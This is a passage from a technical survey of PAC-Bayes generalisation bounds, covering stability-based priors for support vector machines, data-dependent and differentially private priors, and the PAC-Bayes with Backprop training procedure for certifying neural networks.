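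$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0) = \frac{\|A(S)-\bar w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

### From one changed example to the whole sample

To limit this distance, Rivasplata and colleagues defined the *hypothesis sensitivity coefficient* of an algorithm, the furthest its output can move when one example changes:

$$s_n = \sup \big\|A(z_1,\dots,z_i,\dots,z_n) - A(z_1,\dots,z_i',\dots,z_n)\big\|.$$

The supremum runs over every position $i$, every replacement $z_i'$ and every possible data set. The better-known uniform stability, which Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced in 2002, limits the change in the loss instead of the change in the weights. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that *Algorithmic stability and hypothesis complexity* (2017) had already used nearly the same weight-based definition under the name "uniform argument stability".

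If all $n$ examples change, the weights can move by as much as $n s_n$. For a random sample, the typical distance from the average is much smaller, about $\sqrt n\,s_n$, because the effects of independent examples partly cancel. The usual tool for proving this is McDiarmid's inequality, which shows that a function of independent variables stays near its mean if no single variable can change it much. The inequality applies to real-valued functions, but $A(S)$ is a vector, so the proof takes two steps.

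The first step applies McDiarmid's inequality to the scalar distance $\|A(S)-\bar w\|$. Replacing one example changes this distance by at most $s_n$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the distance exceeds its expected value by at most $s_n\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)/2}$.

The second step limits that mean. Imagine revealing the examples one at a time and updating the expected output after each. The vector $A(S)-\bar w$ is the sum of the $n$ updates, and each update has length at most $s_n$. Given the examples already revealed, the next update averages to zero, so the cross terms vanish and the expected squared length of the sum is at most $n s_n^2$. The mean distance is therefore at most $\sqrt n\,s_n$. Together the two steps give

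$$\|A(S)-\bar w\| \le \sqrt n\, s_n\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\delta}\right).$$

The number of weights does not appear, and the result holds even in infinitely many dimensions. Substituting it into the KL term gives the main theorem of the 2018 paper. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, whenever the empirical risk is below the risk,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big) \le \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{n s_n^2}{2\sigma^2}\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\delta}\right)^2 + \log\frac{n+1}{\delta}\right].$$

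The failure probability is $2\delta$ because the PAC-Bayes bound and the distance limit can each fail with probability up to $\delta$. If $s_n$ is of order $1/n$, the first term in the brackets tends to zero as the sample grows, leaving only the logarithm, which comes from an older form of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound.

The theorem covers only the Gaussian posterior centred on the algorithm's output, $A(S)$. Centring the posterior on other weights requires adding their distance from $A(S)$ to the limit, which leaves little room to optimise the posterior afterwards. *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (Maurer, 2024) replaces the worst-case quantity $n s_n^2$ with the actual variance of the learned weights, but it requires $12 n s_n^2 \le \sigma^2$, and under that condition the first term is already negligible next to the logarithm.

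### The bound for support vector machines

The theorem is useful only for an algorithm with a known, small $s_n$, and the paper's one worked example is the support vector machine. In its version, the SVM minimises

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max\{0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot\phi(x_i)\}.$$

The second part is the average hinge loss, to which an example contributes zero only if its score $y_i\,w\cdot\phi(x_i)$ is at least 1. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, changing one example changes the slope of the objective by at most $2/n$. The penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least $\lambda$, so the minimiser moves by at most $2/(\lambda n)$, which is therefore an upper bound on $s_n$.

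SVM software usually takes a parameter $C$ in place of $\lambda$, where $\lambda = 1/(Cn)$. A large $C$ makes training errors expensive and lets the SVM fit the data closely. In these terms $s_n$ is at most $2C$, and the first term of the bound, after the division by $n$, is

$$\frac{2C^2}{\sigma^2}\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\delta}\right)^2.$$

With $\delta = 0.025$, for an overall confidence of 95%, this term is about $11.1\,C^2/\sigma^2$. It does not contain the sample size, so more data does not reduce it if $C$ stays the same. The table shows its effect for 5,760 training examples, noise of $\sigma = 1$ and an assumed empirical error of 0.10.

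| $C$ | First term | Logarithmic term | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0021 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.0021 | 0.297 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 0.0021 | above 0.9999 |

More noise would reduce the first term, but $\sigma = 1$ is already large for an SVM. If the feature vectors have length 1, an example with a score of 1 gets the wrong label in 16% of draws. To reduce the first term at $C = 1$ to its value at $C = 0.01$, the noise would have to be 100 times as large, while the length of the weight vector, which is at most $\sqrt{Cn}$, can grow only tenfold. The bound therefore suits SVMs with strong regularisation, which may not be the most accurate ones.

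It also shares the weakness of Lever and colleagues' result, because the right-hand side is the same for real and random labels.

### Experiments on two data sets

Rivasplata and colleagues ran experiments on the five public data sets that Parrado-Hernández and colleagues had used in 2012. They showed results for the smallest, Pima diabetes (768 examples), and the largest, Ringnorm (7,200 examples), and reported that the other three mostly behaved the same way. They used 80% of each set for training. Their SVMs used a Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by their distance relative to a chosen width. They trained one SVM for each point on a seven-by-seven grid of values for $C$ and the width. $C$ ranged from 1/256 to 4 times a reference value computed from the data, and the width from 1/8 to 8 times the median distance between training points.

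A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, which troubled the paper's reviewers. Independent noise of equal variance in infinitely many directions produces a vector of infinite length, outside the space that contains the SVM's weights. The predictions are still well defined, because the noise in the score of any one input is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma\|\phi(x)\|$. This also gives the empirical risk of the randomised SVM in closed form, so there is no need to sample weights.

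The main comparison was with a prior centred at the origin, and the two bounds needed different treatments of the noise level $\sigma$. With a prior at the origin, rescaling the weights and the noise together changes neither the predictions nor the KL term, so the user can choose $\sigma$ freely after training. With a prior at $\bar w$, each $\sigma$ gives a different prior, so Rivasplata and colleagues used a union bound to account for the search over $\sigma$. They replaced $\delta$ by $\delta/(\tau(\tau+1))$ after $\tau$ evaluations and found that this added very little to the bound.

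On the Pima data, the new bound was tighter almost everywhere for $C$ below 0.5. On Ringnorm it was tighter only for small $C$ and some kernel widths. For larger $C$ it became loose on both data sets, while the bound with the prior at the origin changed little with $C$.

The reported range for Pima is hard to reconcile with the formulas. With a prior at the origin, the corresponding term is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2 n)$, which is at most $C/(2\sigma^2)$ because $\|w\|^2$ is at most $Cn$. So at the same noise level, the new bound can be tighter only for $C$ below about 0.045 when $\delta = 0.025$, and it cannot be tighter at any confidence level for $C$ above 0.25. The numerical search for $\sigma$ may explain the discrepancy, because the bound with the prior at the origin was nearly flat in $\sigma$ and hard to optimise.

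The older stability bounds did much worse. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for the unrandomised SVM and the one from *Algorithmic stability and hypothesis complexity* were both vacuous at almost every grid point. Both start from the hinge loss on the training data, which is much larger than the error rate unless $C$ is large, and both add a penalty that grows with $C$. With 5,760 examples, $C = 0.01$ and 95% confidence, Bousquet and Elisseeff's penalty alone is about 3.75.

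For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes by at most $\gamma$ when one example changes, their general bound on the generalisation gap is of order $(\gamma+1/n)\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$, which is useless once $\gamma$ reaches $1/\sqrt n$. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) improved this to $\sqrt{(\gamma+1/n)\log(1/\delta)}$, and *Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms* (2019) improved it again.

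The preprint by Rivasplata and colleagues described the new bound as apparently the first stability-based bound with non-trivial values. In one of the reviews made public by NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, the reviewer asked for more careful wording because others had already derived bounds from weaker notions of stability. The published abstract restricts the claim to bounds based on "uniform hypothesis stability".

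Rivasplata and colleagues also asked whether the bound could help choose $C$ and the kernel width. On Ringnorm, minimising it selected a randomised SVM with a test error of about 0.12, much lower than that of the SVM selected using the bound with the prior at the origin. They showed results for a single random split, but found the qualitative results insensitive to the choice of split. They did not compare their bound with one that uses a prior learned from part of the data. In the 2012 experiments, the prior SVM with such a prior had an average *certificate* of 0.046 on Ringnorm, well below the test error of 0.12.

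### Why the bound does not carry over to deep networks

Rivasplata and colleagues suggested, as a next step, finding the sensitivity coefficients of neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which could then give non-vacuous certificates. Such certificates are difficult to get because the theorem takes the coefficient $s_n$ as a maximum over all data sets, including those with random labels. If a training method memorises random two-class labels, and the network still fits them after noise of size $\sigma$, the right-hand side of the bound must be at least $\log 2$. With $\delta = 0.025$ and a large sample, $s_n$ must then be at least about $\sigma/2$, so the certificate on real data cannot be below 0.5. Only a training method that cannot memorise random labels, or cannot do so robustly, could have a small enough coefficient.

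Known limits on the sensitivity of gradient training are also far too large. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, derived such limits for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the slope and curvature of the loss are at most 1, then changing one example moves the weights after training time $t$ by at most

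- $2/(\lambda n)$ if the training objective has curvature of at least $\lambda$ everywhere, like the SVM's
- $2t/n$ if it is merely convex
- $2(e^t-1)/n$ if it is not convex, as for a deep network.

With 60,000 examples, $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.025$, the last of these limits gives a limit on the KL term of about 4 at $t = 5$ and about 90,000 at $t = 10$. The second value gives a certificate of 0.78 even if the network makes no training errors. These are worst-case limits, and a real network may move much less, but a certificate needs a proved limit. Step sizes that shrink in proportion to $1/t$ avoid the exponential growth, though training may then fail to converge. Chen and colleagues used the stability result indirectly, to narrow down the set of networks that training can reach, and then bounded the complexity of that set. On CIFAR-10 the resulting quantity correlated well with the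 true generalisation gap of a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers.

Other work looks for networks whose training is close to convex. *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves uniform stability for three-layer networks by showing that the curvature along the relevant paths is at worst slightly negative, to a degree that depends on the width. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls uniform stability "deliberately stringent" and notes that much modern theory relies on weaker or data-dependent notions.

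A better stability proof might still not give a non-vacuous bound. The prior centred on $\bar w$ is a fixed prior, and in the case from *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, even the best fixed prior gives a vacuous bound.

### Later approaches

One line of work puts the prior on the random choices inside the training algorithm instead of on the weights. For stochastic gradient descent, these are the examples it picks at each step. The prior can be uniform sampling, and the posterior a sampling scheme that favours informative examples. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) combined this idea with stability and included a stability proof for strongly convex objectives. *Toward Better PAC-Bayes Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Zhou, Lei and Kabán, 2023) removed the need for strong convexity and improved the rate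 by up to a factor of $\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms. Its results for gradient descent cover only convex problems, so they do not apply to deep networks. *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (2025) extended the approach to tasks where the loss compares two examples at a time.

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, obtained bounds close to the test error for neural networks without splitting the data or assuming stability. They studied the Gibbs posterior $\hat G_\beta$, for which earlier bounds become vacuous for large networks once $\beta$ exceeds $n$. They started from an exact formula for the logarithm of the posterior's density relative to the prior. For a network drawn from the posterior that has no training errors, this logarithm equals the area under the curve of average training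 error against $\beta$, from $\beta = 0$ up to the value in use. The training error ends near zero for both real and random labels, but it falls at much smaller $\beta$ for real labels, so the area is smaller and the bound tighter.

Maurer and colleagues approximated the Gibbs posterior with Langevin methods, which add noise to gradient descent, but the known convergence guarantees for these methods are too weak for a certificate that is both rigorous and practical. They therefore calibrated the area with random labels, for which the true two-class error is 0.5. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the calibrated values were above the test error but close to it. The calibration is a heuristic, so these values are not risk certificates.

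## Can the prior depend on the same data that certify the network?

The prior can depend on the same data that certify the network if the bound includes an extra term for the dependence. The methods so far kept the prior independent of those data, either by splitting the sample or by centring the prior on an average over all samples. In *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) proved an inequality that holds even for a prior fitted to the full sample. The inequality contains a quantity that can be enormous for such a prior, so a usable bound needs a limit on that quantity. They derived such a limit for three cases.

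### Priors as functions of the data

A *stochastic kernel* is a rule that assigns a distribution $Q_s$ over weights to each possible sample $s$. (For any measurable set $B$, the probability $Q_s(B)$ must be a measurable function of $s$.) Training a network and adding Gaussian noise to the final weights defines a kernel. A data-free prior is a constant kernel, which assigns the same distribution to every sample. In the theorem, both the posterior $Q_S$ and the prior $Q^0_S$ are kernels.

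Let $f(s,w)$ be any measurable function of the sample and the weights. Its *exponential moment* under the prior is

$$\xi = \mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q^0_S}\big[e^{f(S,w)}\big].$$

Then for any kernel $Q$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q_S}[f(S,w)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|Q^0_S) + \log\frac{\xi}{\delta}.$$

This is one half of the paper's Theorem 1, and the other half is a version for a single network drawn from the posterior. Theorem 2 applies it to functions of the form $f(s,w) = F(L(w), \hat L_s(w))$ with $F$ convex. By Jensen's inequality, the averages can move inside $F$:

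$$F\big(L(Q_S),\hat L_S(Q_S)\big) \le \mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|Q^0_S) + \log\frac{\xi}{\delta}.$$

Choosing $F(x,y) = n\,\mathrm{kl}(y\|x)$ gives the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, with $\xi$ in place of $2\sqrt n$, and choosing $F(x,y) = 2n(x-y)^2$ gives a McAllester-type bound. Earlier general templates like this one covered only data-free priors.

### Why the usual bounds need a fixed prior

The proof is short. It starts from a quantity that combines $f$ with the log-ratio of the two densities:

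$$D = f(S,w) - \log\frac{dQ_S}{dQ^0_S}(w).$$

Averaging $e^D$ over weights from the posterior gives the same result as averaging $e^f$ over weights from the prior, because the density ratio converts one average into the other. The mean of $e^D$ over samples and posterior weights is therefore $\xi$.

For a fixed sample, the posterior average of $D$ is the posterior average of $f$ minus the KL term. By Jensen's inequality, it is at most the logarithm of the posterior average of $e^D$. This second average is a non-negative function of the sample with mean $\xi$, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $\xi/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms gives the theorem.

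These steps do not require a data-free prior, a bounded loss or independent examples, which the usual bounds assume only to bound $\xi$. With a data-free prior, we can swap the order of the averages over samples and weights in $\xi$, which for the PAC-Bayes-kl bound leads to Maurer's upper bound of $2\sqrt n$. This swap is invalid when the prior depends on the data, so $\xi$ must be bounded another way.

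In the earlier coin-toss example, where the prior had memorised all 55,000 labels, $\xi = 2^{55{,}000}$, so $(\log\xi)/n = \log 2$. With the empirical risk and KL term both zero, the theorem gives a bound of 0.50003, just above the true risk, instead of the false certificate of 0.00018. $\xi$ can be computed here only because the data distribution is known.

### One kernel or all posteriors

The theorem holds for one kernel $Q$ fixed in advance, whereas the usual bounds hold for all posteriors simultaneously. A single kernel can describe a whole training procedure, including a search over settings and a rule for choosing among the results, but the user cannot change that procedure after looking at the data. Despite this restriction, Rivasplata and colleagues favored the kernel form, arguing that the usual statement hides how the posterior depends on the data.

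The uniform form turns out to cost nothing extra. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality, a standard result about the KL divergence, states that for any sample and every distribution $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[f(S,w)] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0_S) \le \log \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q^0_S}\big[e^{f(S,w)}\big].$$

The right-hand side does not contain $Q$. By Markov's inequality it is at most $\log(\xi/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and when that happens the bound holds for every $Q$ at once. Maurer stated the theorem in this form in 2024, with essentially this proof.

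Some later work kept the kernel for the posterior but went back to a data-free prior. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, describe bounds in which the random object is the set of all weights that training visits, instead of one weight vector. These bounds contain a term that measures how strongly the set depends on the data. The term is intractable for practical optimisers, so the newest results replace it with stability assumptions.

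### A Gibbs prior

The first of the three cases is the Gibbs distribution $\hat G_\beta$, which favours weights with low empirical risk on the full sample, more strongly as $\beta$ grows. Rivasplata and colleagues chose $F(x,y) = \sqrt n\,(x-y)$ and showed that, for a loss between 0 and 1,

$$L(Q_S) - \hat L_S(Q_S) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|\hat G_\beta) + 2\left(1+\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt n}\right) + \log\frac{1+\sqrt e}{\delta}\right].$$

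The proof uses stability. Replacing one example changes the empirical risk of any network by at most $1/n$, so $\hat G_\beta$ changes little if $\beta$ is small compared with $n$. The average loss on an example in the sample is then close to the average loss on a new example.

The bound has no $\log n$ term, unlike most PAC-Bayes bounds, but it divides the KL term by $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. With 60,000 examples, $\sqrt n$ is about 245, so a KL term of 1,000 adds 4.1 to the limit on the gap, which makes the bound vacuous. The same KL term adds about 0.09 in the square-root bound with a data-free prior. The KL term adds less in the new bound only when it is below one half. Even when the posterior equals the prior, so that the KL term is zero, the limit on the gap is 0.43 for $\beta = 6{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.025$.

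Maurer found a simpler argument that gives much tighter results. Changing one example changes the logarithm of the density of $\hat G_\beta$ by at most $2\beta/n$, and a function of independent examples with such small differences stays close to its mean. For $F(x,y) = \lambda(x-y)$ this yields $\log\xi \le (\lambda+2\beta)^2/(8n)$. Substituting it into the uniform theorem with $\lambda = 2\beta$ gives, for all $Q$ simultaneously,

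$$L(Q) - \hat L_S(Q) \le \frac{\beta}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat G_\beta)+\log(1/\delta)}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 6{,}000$ the limit on the gap is now 0.10 when the posterior equals the prior, and 0.18 when the KL term is 1,000. The bound is still vacuous once $\beta$ reaches $n$, and Maurer thought it unlikely that his methods could go further without very strong assumptions. A practical obstacle is that the KL term contains the normalising constant of $\hat G_\beta$, which is very hard to estimate for a large network.

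The same approach covers a Gaussian prior centred on the actual output of a stable algorithm, $A(S)$, instead of its unknown average. If $12ns_n^2 \le \sigma^2$, where $s_n$ is the sensitivity coefficient, the dependence on the sample adds at most one half to the numerator, but the KL term is doubled. This condition is strict, since for a support vector machine with 5,760 examples and $\sigma = 1$, the known upper bound on $s_n$ satisfies it only if $C$ is at most 0.0019.

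### Linear regression with the square loss

Another of the three cases uses an unbounded loss, half the squared error, with a linear predictor $x \mapsto w\cdot x$ that has $d$ weights. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $1/(\gamma\lambda)$, and the user may choose $\lambda$ after seeing the data.

No concentration inequality is necessary here, because the average of $e^f$ over the prior is a Gaussian integral with an exact solution for each sample. Write $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$ for the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\hat\Sigma$ for its sample counterpart. If $\lambda$ is large enough to make $\lambda I + \hat\Sigma - \Sigma$ positive definite, the proof gives

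$$L(Q_S) - \hat L_S(Q_S) \le \min_w L(w) + \frac1\gamma\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|Q^0_S) + \frac12\log\frac{\lambda^d}{\det(\lambda I+\hat\Sigma-\Sigma)}\right].$$

This holds with probability one, so choosing the best of several values of $\lambda$ does not require a union bound. However, it yields no certificate, because the right-hand side contains two unknowns, the true covariance matrix and the risk of the best linear predictor. If the labels are noisy, the first term does not shrink with more data, although a sharper version replaces it with a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ when the best predictor's errors are bounded. Also, only the prior's width can depend on the data, so its centre stays at zero instead of moving towards good weights.

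### Differentially private priors

In the remaining case, a differentially private algorithm chooses the prior, and a user can compute the resulting bound. A randomised algorithm is *ε-differentially private* if changing one example multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most $e^\varepsilon$. The idea comes from the analysis of sensitive data, where the output should reveal almost nothing about any one person's record. A prior chosen this way reflects the data distribution more than the particular sample. Dziugaite and Roy proved the first bounds of this kind, and Rivasplata and colleagues generalised their argument to convert any PAC-Bayes bound with a data-free prior into one with a differentially private prior.

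In a crude version of the argument, we change all $n$ examples one at a time. Any probability then changes by a factor of at most $e^{n\varepsilon}$, which adds $n\varepsilon$ to the numerator of the bound, or 6,000 with 60,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

A better version uses *max-information*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015. It compares the real situation, in which the prior comes from the sample $S$, with an imaginary one in which it comes from an independent sample. The max-information with slack $\alpha$ is the smallest $k$ such that every event satisfies

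$$\Pr(\text{event, real}) \le e^k\,\Pr(\text{event, imaginary}) + \alpha.$$

In the imaginary situation, the PAC-Bayes bound with confidence $1-\delta'$ fails with probability at most $\delta'$, because the prior is independent of $S$. In the real one, it fails with probability at most $e^k\delta' + \alpha$, which equals $\delta$ for $\alpha = \delta/2$ and $\delta' = e^{-k}\delta/2$. The bound contains $\log(1/\delta') = k + \log(2/\delta)$, so using the same data adds $k$ to the numerator.

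For an ε-private choice, Dwork and colleagues showed that $k$ is at most $n\varepsilon^2/2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{(n/2)\log(2/\alpha)}$. As with stable algorithms, the effects of independent examples partly cancel, which is why $\varepsilon$ appears squared in the main term. The result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(Q)\|L(Q)\big) \le \frac1n\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0_S) + \log\frac{4\sqrt n}{\delta} + \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac n2\log\frac4\delta}\right].$$

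The constant in the main term has decreased over time. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used an earlier form of the theorem, in which this term was $2n\varepsilon^2$. *From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) reduced it to $n\varepsilon^2/8$, with $\log(2/\delta)$ under the square root. The order $n\varepsilon^2$ is known to be optimal, so only the constant can improve further.

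The table shows the privacy penalties for 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.025$. The certificates assume an empirical error of 0.05 and a KL term of zero. Without the privacy penalty, the certificate would be 0.054.

| $\varepsilon$ | Cost, 2018 theorem | Certificate | Cost, 2026 theorem | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.055 | 4 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 339 | 0.077 | 111 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 30,390 | 0.507 | 7,860 | 0.238 |

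After division by $n$, the main term is $\varepsilon^2/2$ or $\varepsilon^2/8$, regardless of sample size. More data therefore help only if they let us learn a good prior with a smaller $\varepsilon$. The theorem also requires independent examples from one distribution, which, as *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* points out, excludes data gathered under a changing decision policy.

The choice of the prior has to be private. A typical method draws one weight vector from a private algorithm and centres a Gaussian on it. The Gaussian is equally private because it is computed from that draw alone. Rivasplata and colleagues instead required that the prior's own density change by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$ when one example changes. This makes a single draw from the prior private. But the bound uses the whole density, which is a fixed function of the sample and can reveal far more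 about it than a single draw can, so the limit on max-information does not directly apply. Maurer's method can handle such densities and gives the same main term, $n\varepsilon^2/2$, but it counts the KL term twice.

### Private priors from Langevin dynamics

Dziugaite and Roy centred their prior on a draw from a Gibbs distribution, $\hat G_\beta$. If the loss has a range of $\Delta$, one draw is $\varepsilon$-differentially private with $\varepsilon = 2\beta\Delta/n$. They trained with a cross-entropy loss capped at 4, so with 50,000 images and $\beta = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.16 and the main privacy term is about 0.013 after dividing by $n$.

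Drawing weights exactly from the Gibbs distribution is infeasible for a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Under certain technical conditions, the distribution of SGLD's weights approaches the Gibbs distribution as training continues, but this convergence does not make SGLD ε-private after any finite number of steps. The available results guaranteed only a weaker kind of privacy, which may fail with a small probability, and the noise it required reduced accuracy too much.

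Their way around the problem was to show that the prior's centre $w$ need not be private, as long as it is close to one that is. Suppose the prior has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and the squared distance between the two centres is at most $C$ with high probability. Then the extra cost in the numerator is at most

$$\frac{C}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt C}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\|v-w\|.$$

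Calculating $C$ requires an assumption about how fast SGLD converges, with constants that may grow exponentially in $\beta$. Dziugaite and Roy could not measure this convergence in their experiments, so the numbers below are estimates, not risk certificates.

The experiments had two stages. First, SGLD with a small $\beta$ produced the centre of the prior. SGLD then continued with a larger $\beta$ and a penalty on the distance from that centre to produce the posterior. The table gives the 2018 results for ten-class MNIST and a fully connected network with 600 units per hidden layer, with $\beta = 1{,}000$ in the first stage.

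| $\beta$ in the second stage | Test error | Bound with private prior | Bound of Lever and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 30,000 | 0.07 | 0.35 | vacuous |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.65 | vacuous |

The private prior gave a tighter bound than the fixed Gibbs prior of Lever and colleagues at every $\beta$ in the table, but the bound loosened as the network became more accurate, and at $\beta = 300{,}000$ it was vacuous too. Part of the looseness comes from estimating the KL term. For a Gibbs posterior, this term equals $-\beta\hat L_S(Q) - \log Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{-\beta\hat L_S(w)}$ over the prior. Dziugaite and Roy replaced $-\beta\hat L_S(Q)$ with its upper limit, zero, and estimated $Z$ from 100,000 draws. In so many dimensions, hardly any draws land on the low-loss weights that dominate $Z$, so the estimate of the KL term is far too high.

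Dziugaite and Roy examined the bound in more detail on an artificial problem with 50 training examples and a network with 100 hidden units. The bound followed the error even at values of $\beta$ where the same network would overfit random labels and the bound of Lever and colleagues was vacuous. The measured error did not exceed a bound in any of the experiments. This is weak evidence that SGLD had converged, because, as they acknowledged, loose bounds could also hide a failure to converge.

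### Priors from private gradient descent

Lampert and colleagues closed this gap between the theorem and the algorithm in 2026. They used DP-SGD, the standard method for training networks privately, which caps the length of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to every update. DP-SGD satisfies two definitions of privacy that are weaker than ε-privacy, but not ε-privacy itself. The first, $(\varepsilon,\delta_p)$-privacy, allows probabilities to exceed the $e^\varepsilon$ limit by up to a small amount $\delta_p$. The second, Rényi privacy, limits a family of divergences between the output distributions on neighbouring data sets.

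Lampert and colleagues derived explicit limits on the max-information under both definitions. Under the first, no finite limit exists if the slack $\alpha$ is below $n\delta_p$. With 60,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.0125$, a finite limit therefore requires $\delta_p$ to be at most about two in ten million. They also derived a limit for DP-SGD that uses each example only once. This limit depends on the noise level, the batch size and the number of steps, and is tighter than the general ones in most settings.

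They trained a network with 1.2 million weights on MNIST and compared three priors. The fourth column gives the whole right-hand side of the bound, including the KL term and the max-information.

| Prior | Max-information | Empirical error | Right-hand side | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free | none | 0.104 | 0.136 | 0.325 |
| DP-SGD, each example used once | 1,381 | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.273 |
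| DP-SGD, several passes with random batches | 1,224 | 0.144 | 0.025 | 0.233 |

Both private priors gave tighter certificates than the data-free one. They reduced the right-hand side by a factor of four to five, and most of the remainder was the max-information. However, the empirical error rose, because the noise that makes the prior private also makes it less accurate. Random batches worked better than a single pass because the randomness improves the privacy guarantee and several passes train a better prior.

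On CIFAR-10, the private prior gave a certificate of 0.716 for a network with about 10,000 weights, compared with 0.738 for a data-free prior. For networks with 5.9 and 13.2 million weights, the data-free prior gave vacuous certificates, while the private prior gave 0.782 and 0.757. Guessing has an error rate of 0.9 on this task, so the certificates are informative but weak. According to Lampert and colleagues, they are the first non-vacuous certificates for networks of this size that use neither compression nor a data split and cover a training algorithm people use in practice.

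A data split gives much tighter certificates. In 2021 Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a certificate of 0.030 on MNIST with a prior learned from half of the training data, although their network was smaller. Lampert and colleagues did not dispute that such certificates are valid, but objected that the bound does not cover the training of the prior and so does not explain why the prior avoids overfitting. With a private prior, the bound also covers that part of training. This is no advantage to a user who only wants a low certificate, and Lampert and colleagues warned against reading their results as a guide for practitioners.

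## How is a network trained and certified with a learned prior?

*PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (PBB) is a complete training procedure for neural networks that uses the data split. It trains a distribution over the weights by gradient descent on a PAC-Bayes bound. Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári named the method in their 2019 paper of the same title, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues developed the version described here. Their goal is *self-certified learning*, which uses all available data both to learn a predictor and to give a tight certificate for it.

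### The procedure

With $n$ training examples, $m$ of them in the prior set, the steps are:

1. Draw random initial weights and train an ordinary network on the prior set. Its final weights become the centre $\mu^0$ of the prior.
2. Choose one standard deviation $\sigma_0$ for all weights. The prior is a Gaussian with centre $\mu^0$ and this standard deviation in every direction.
3. Start the posterior as a copy of the prior, but with a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ that can change separately for each weight.
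4. Adjust all the means and standard deviations by stochastic gradient descent on a PAC-Bayes objective, using all $n$ examples.
5. Compute the certificate on the $n-m$ examples of the certificate set.

By default, half of the data goes to the prior set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the prior easily overfits these examples, so they trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step. An overfitted prior would still give a valid certificate, but its centre would be a worse classifier. The posterior needed no dropout because the KL term already limits overfitting. Each stage made 100 passes through its data in batches of 250. For the 60,000 MNIST images, this took 12,000 steps for the prior and 24,000 for the posterior.

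For $\sigma_0$ they tried seven values between 0.005 and 0.1. Larger values made training unstable, and with smaller ones the posterior explored too little of the weight space. Halving $\sigma_0$ also makes the same movement of the mean four times as expensive in the KL term. (A follow-up by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also learned the prior's standard deviations from data, instead of only its centre.)

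With a learned prior, the objective in step 4 is not a valid bound, because its empirical risk includes examples used to fit the prior and it divides the KL term by $n$, whereas the certificate divides by $n-m$. The certificate is still valid, because the bound in step 5 holds for every posterior, however the user found it.

### Three training objectives

Because the inverse of the binary kl has no simple formula, PBB minimises a looser bound in closed form. As before, $q$ is the empirical risk, $p$ the risk and $c$ the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, which then reads $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \le c$. The *classic* objective follows from Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge 2(p-q)^2$:

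$$f_{\text{classic}} = q + \sqrt{c/2}.$$

Dziugaite and Roy minimised essentially this function in 2017. They knew that it is loose for small $q$, but it is easier to minimise when $c$ is so large that the bound is vacuous. The exact inverse is then too flat to guide gradient descent, while the square root still has a useful slope.

The other two objectives start from a refined form of Pinsker's inequality, valid for $q < p$:

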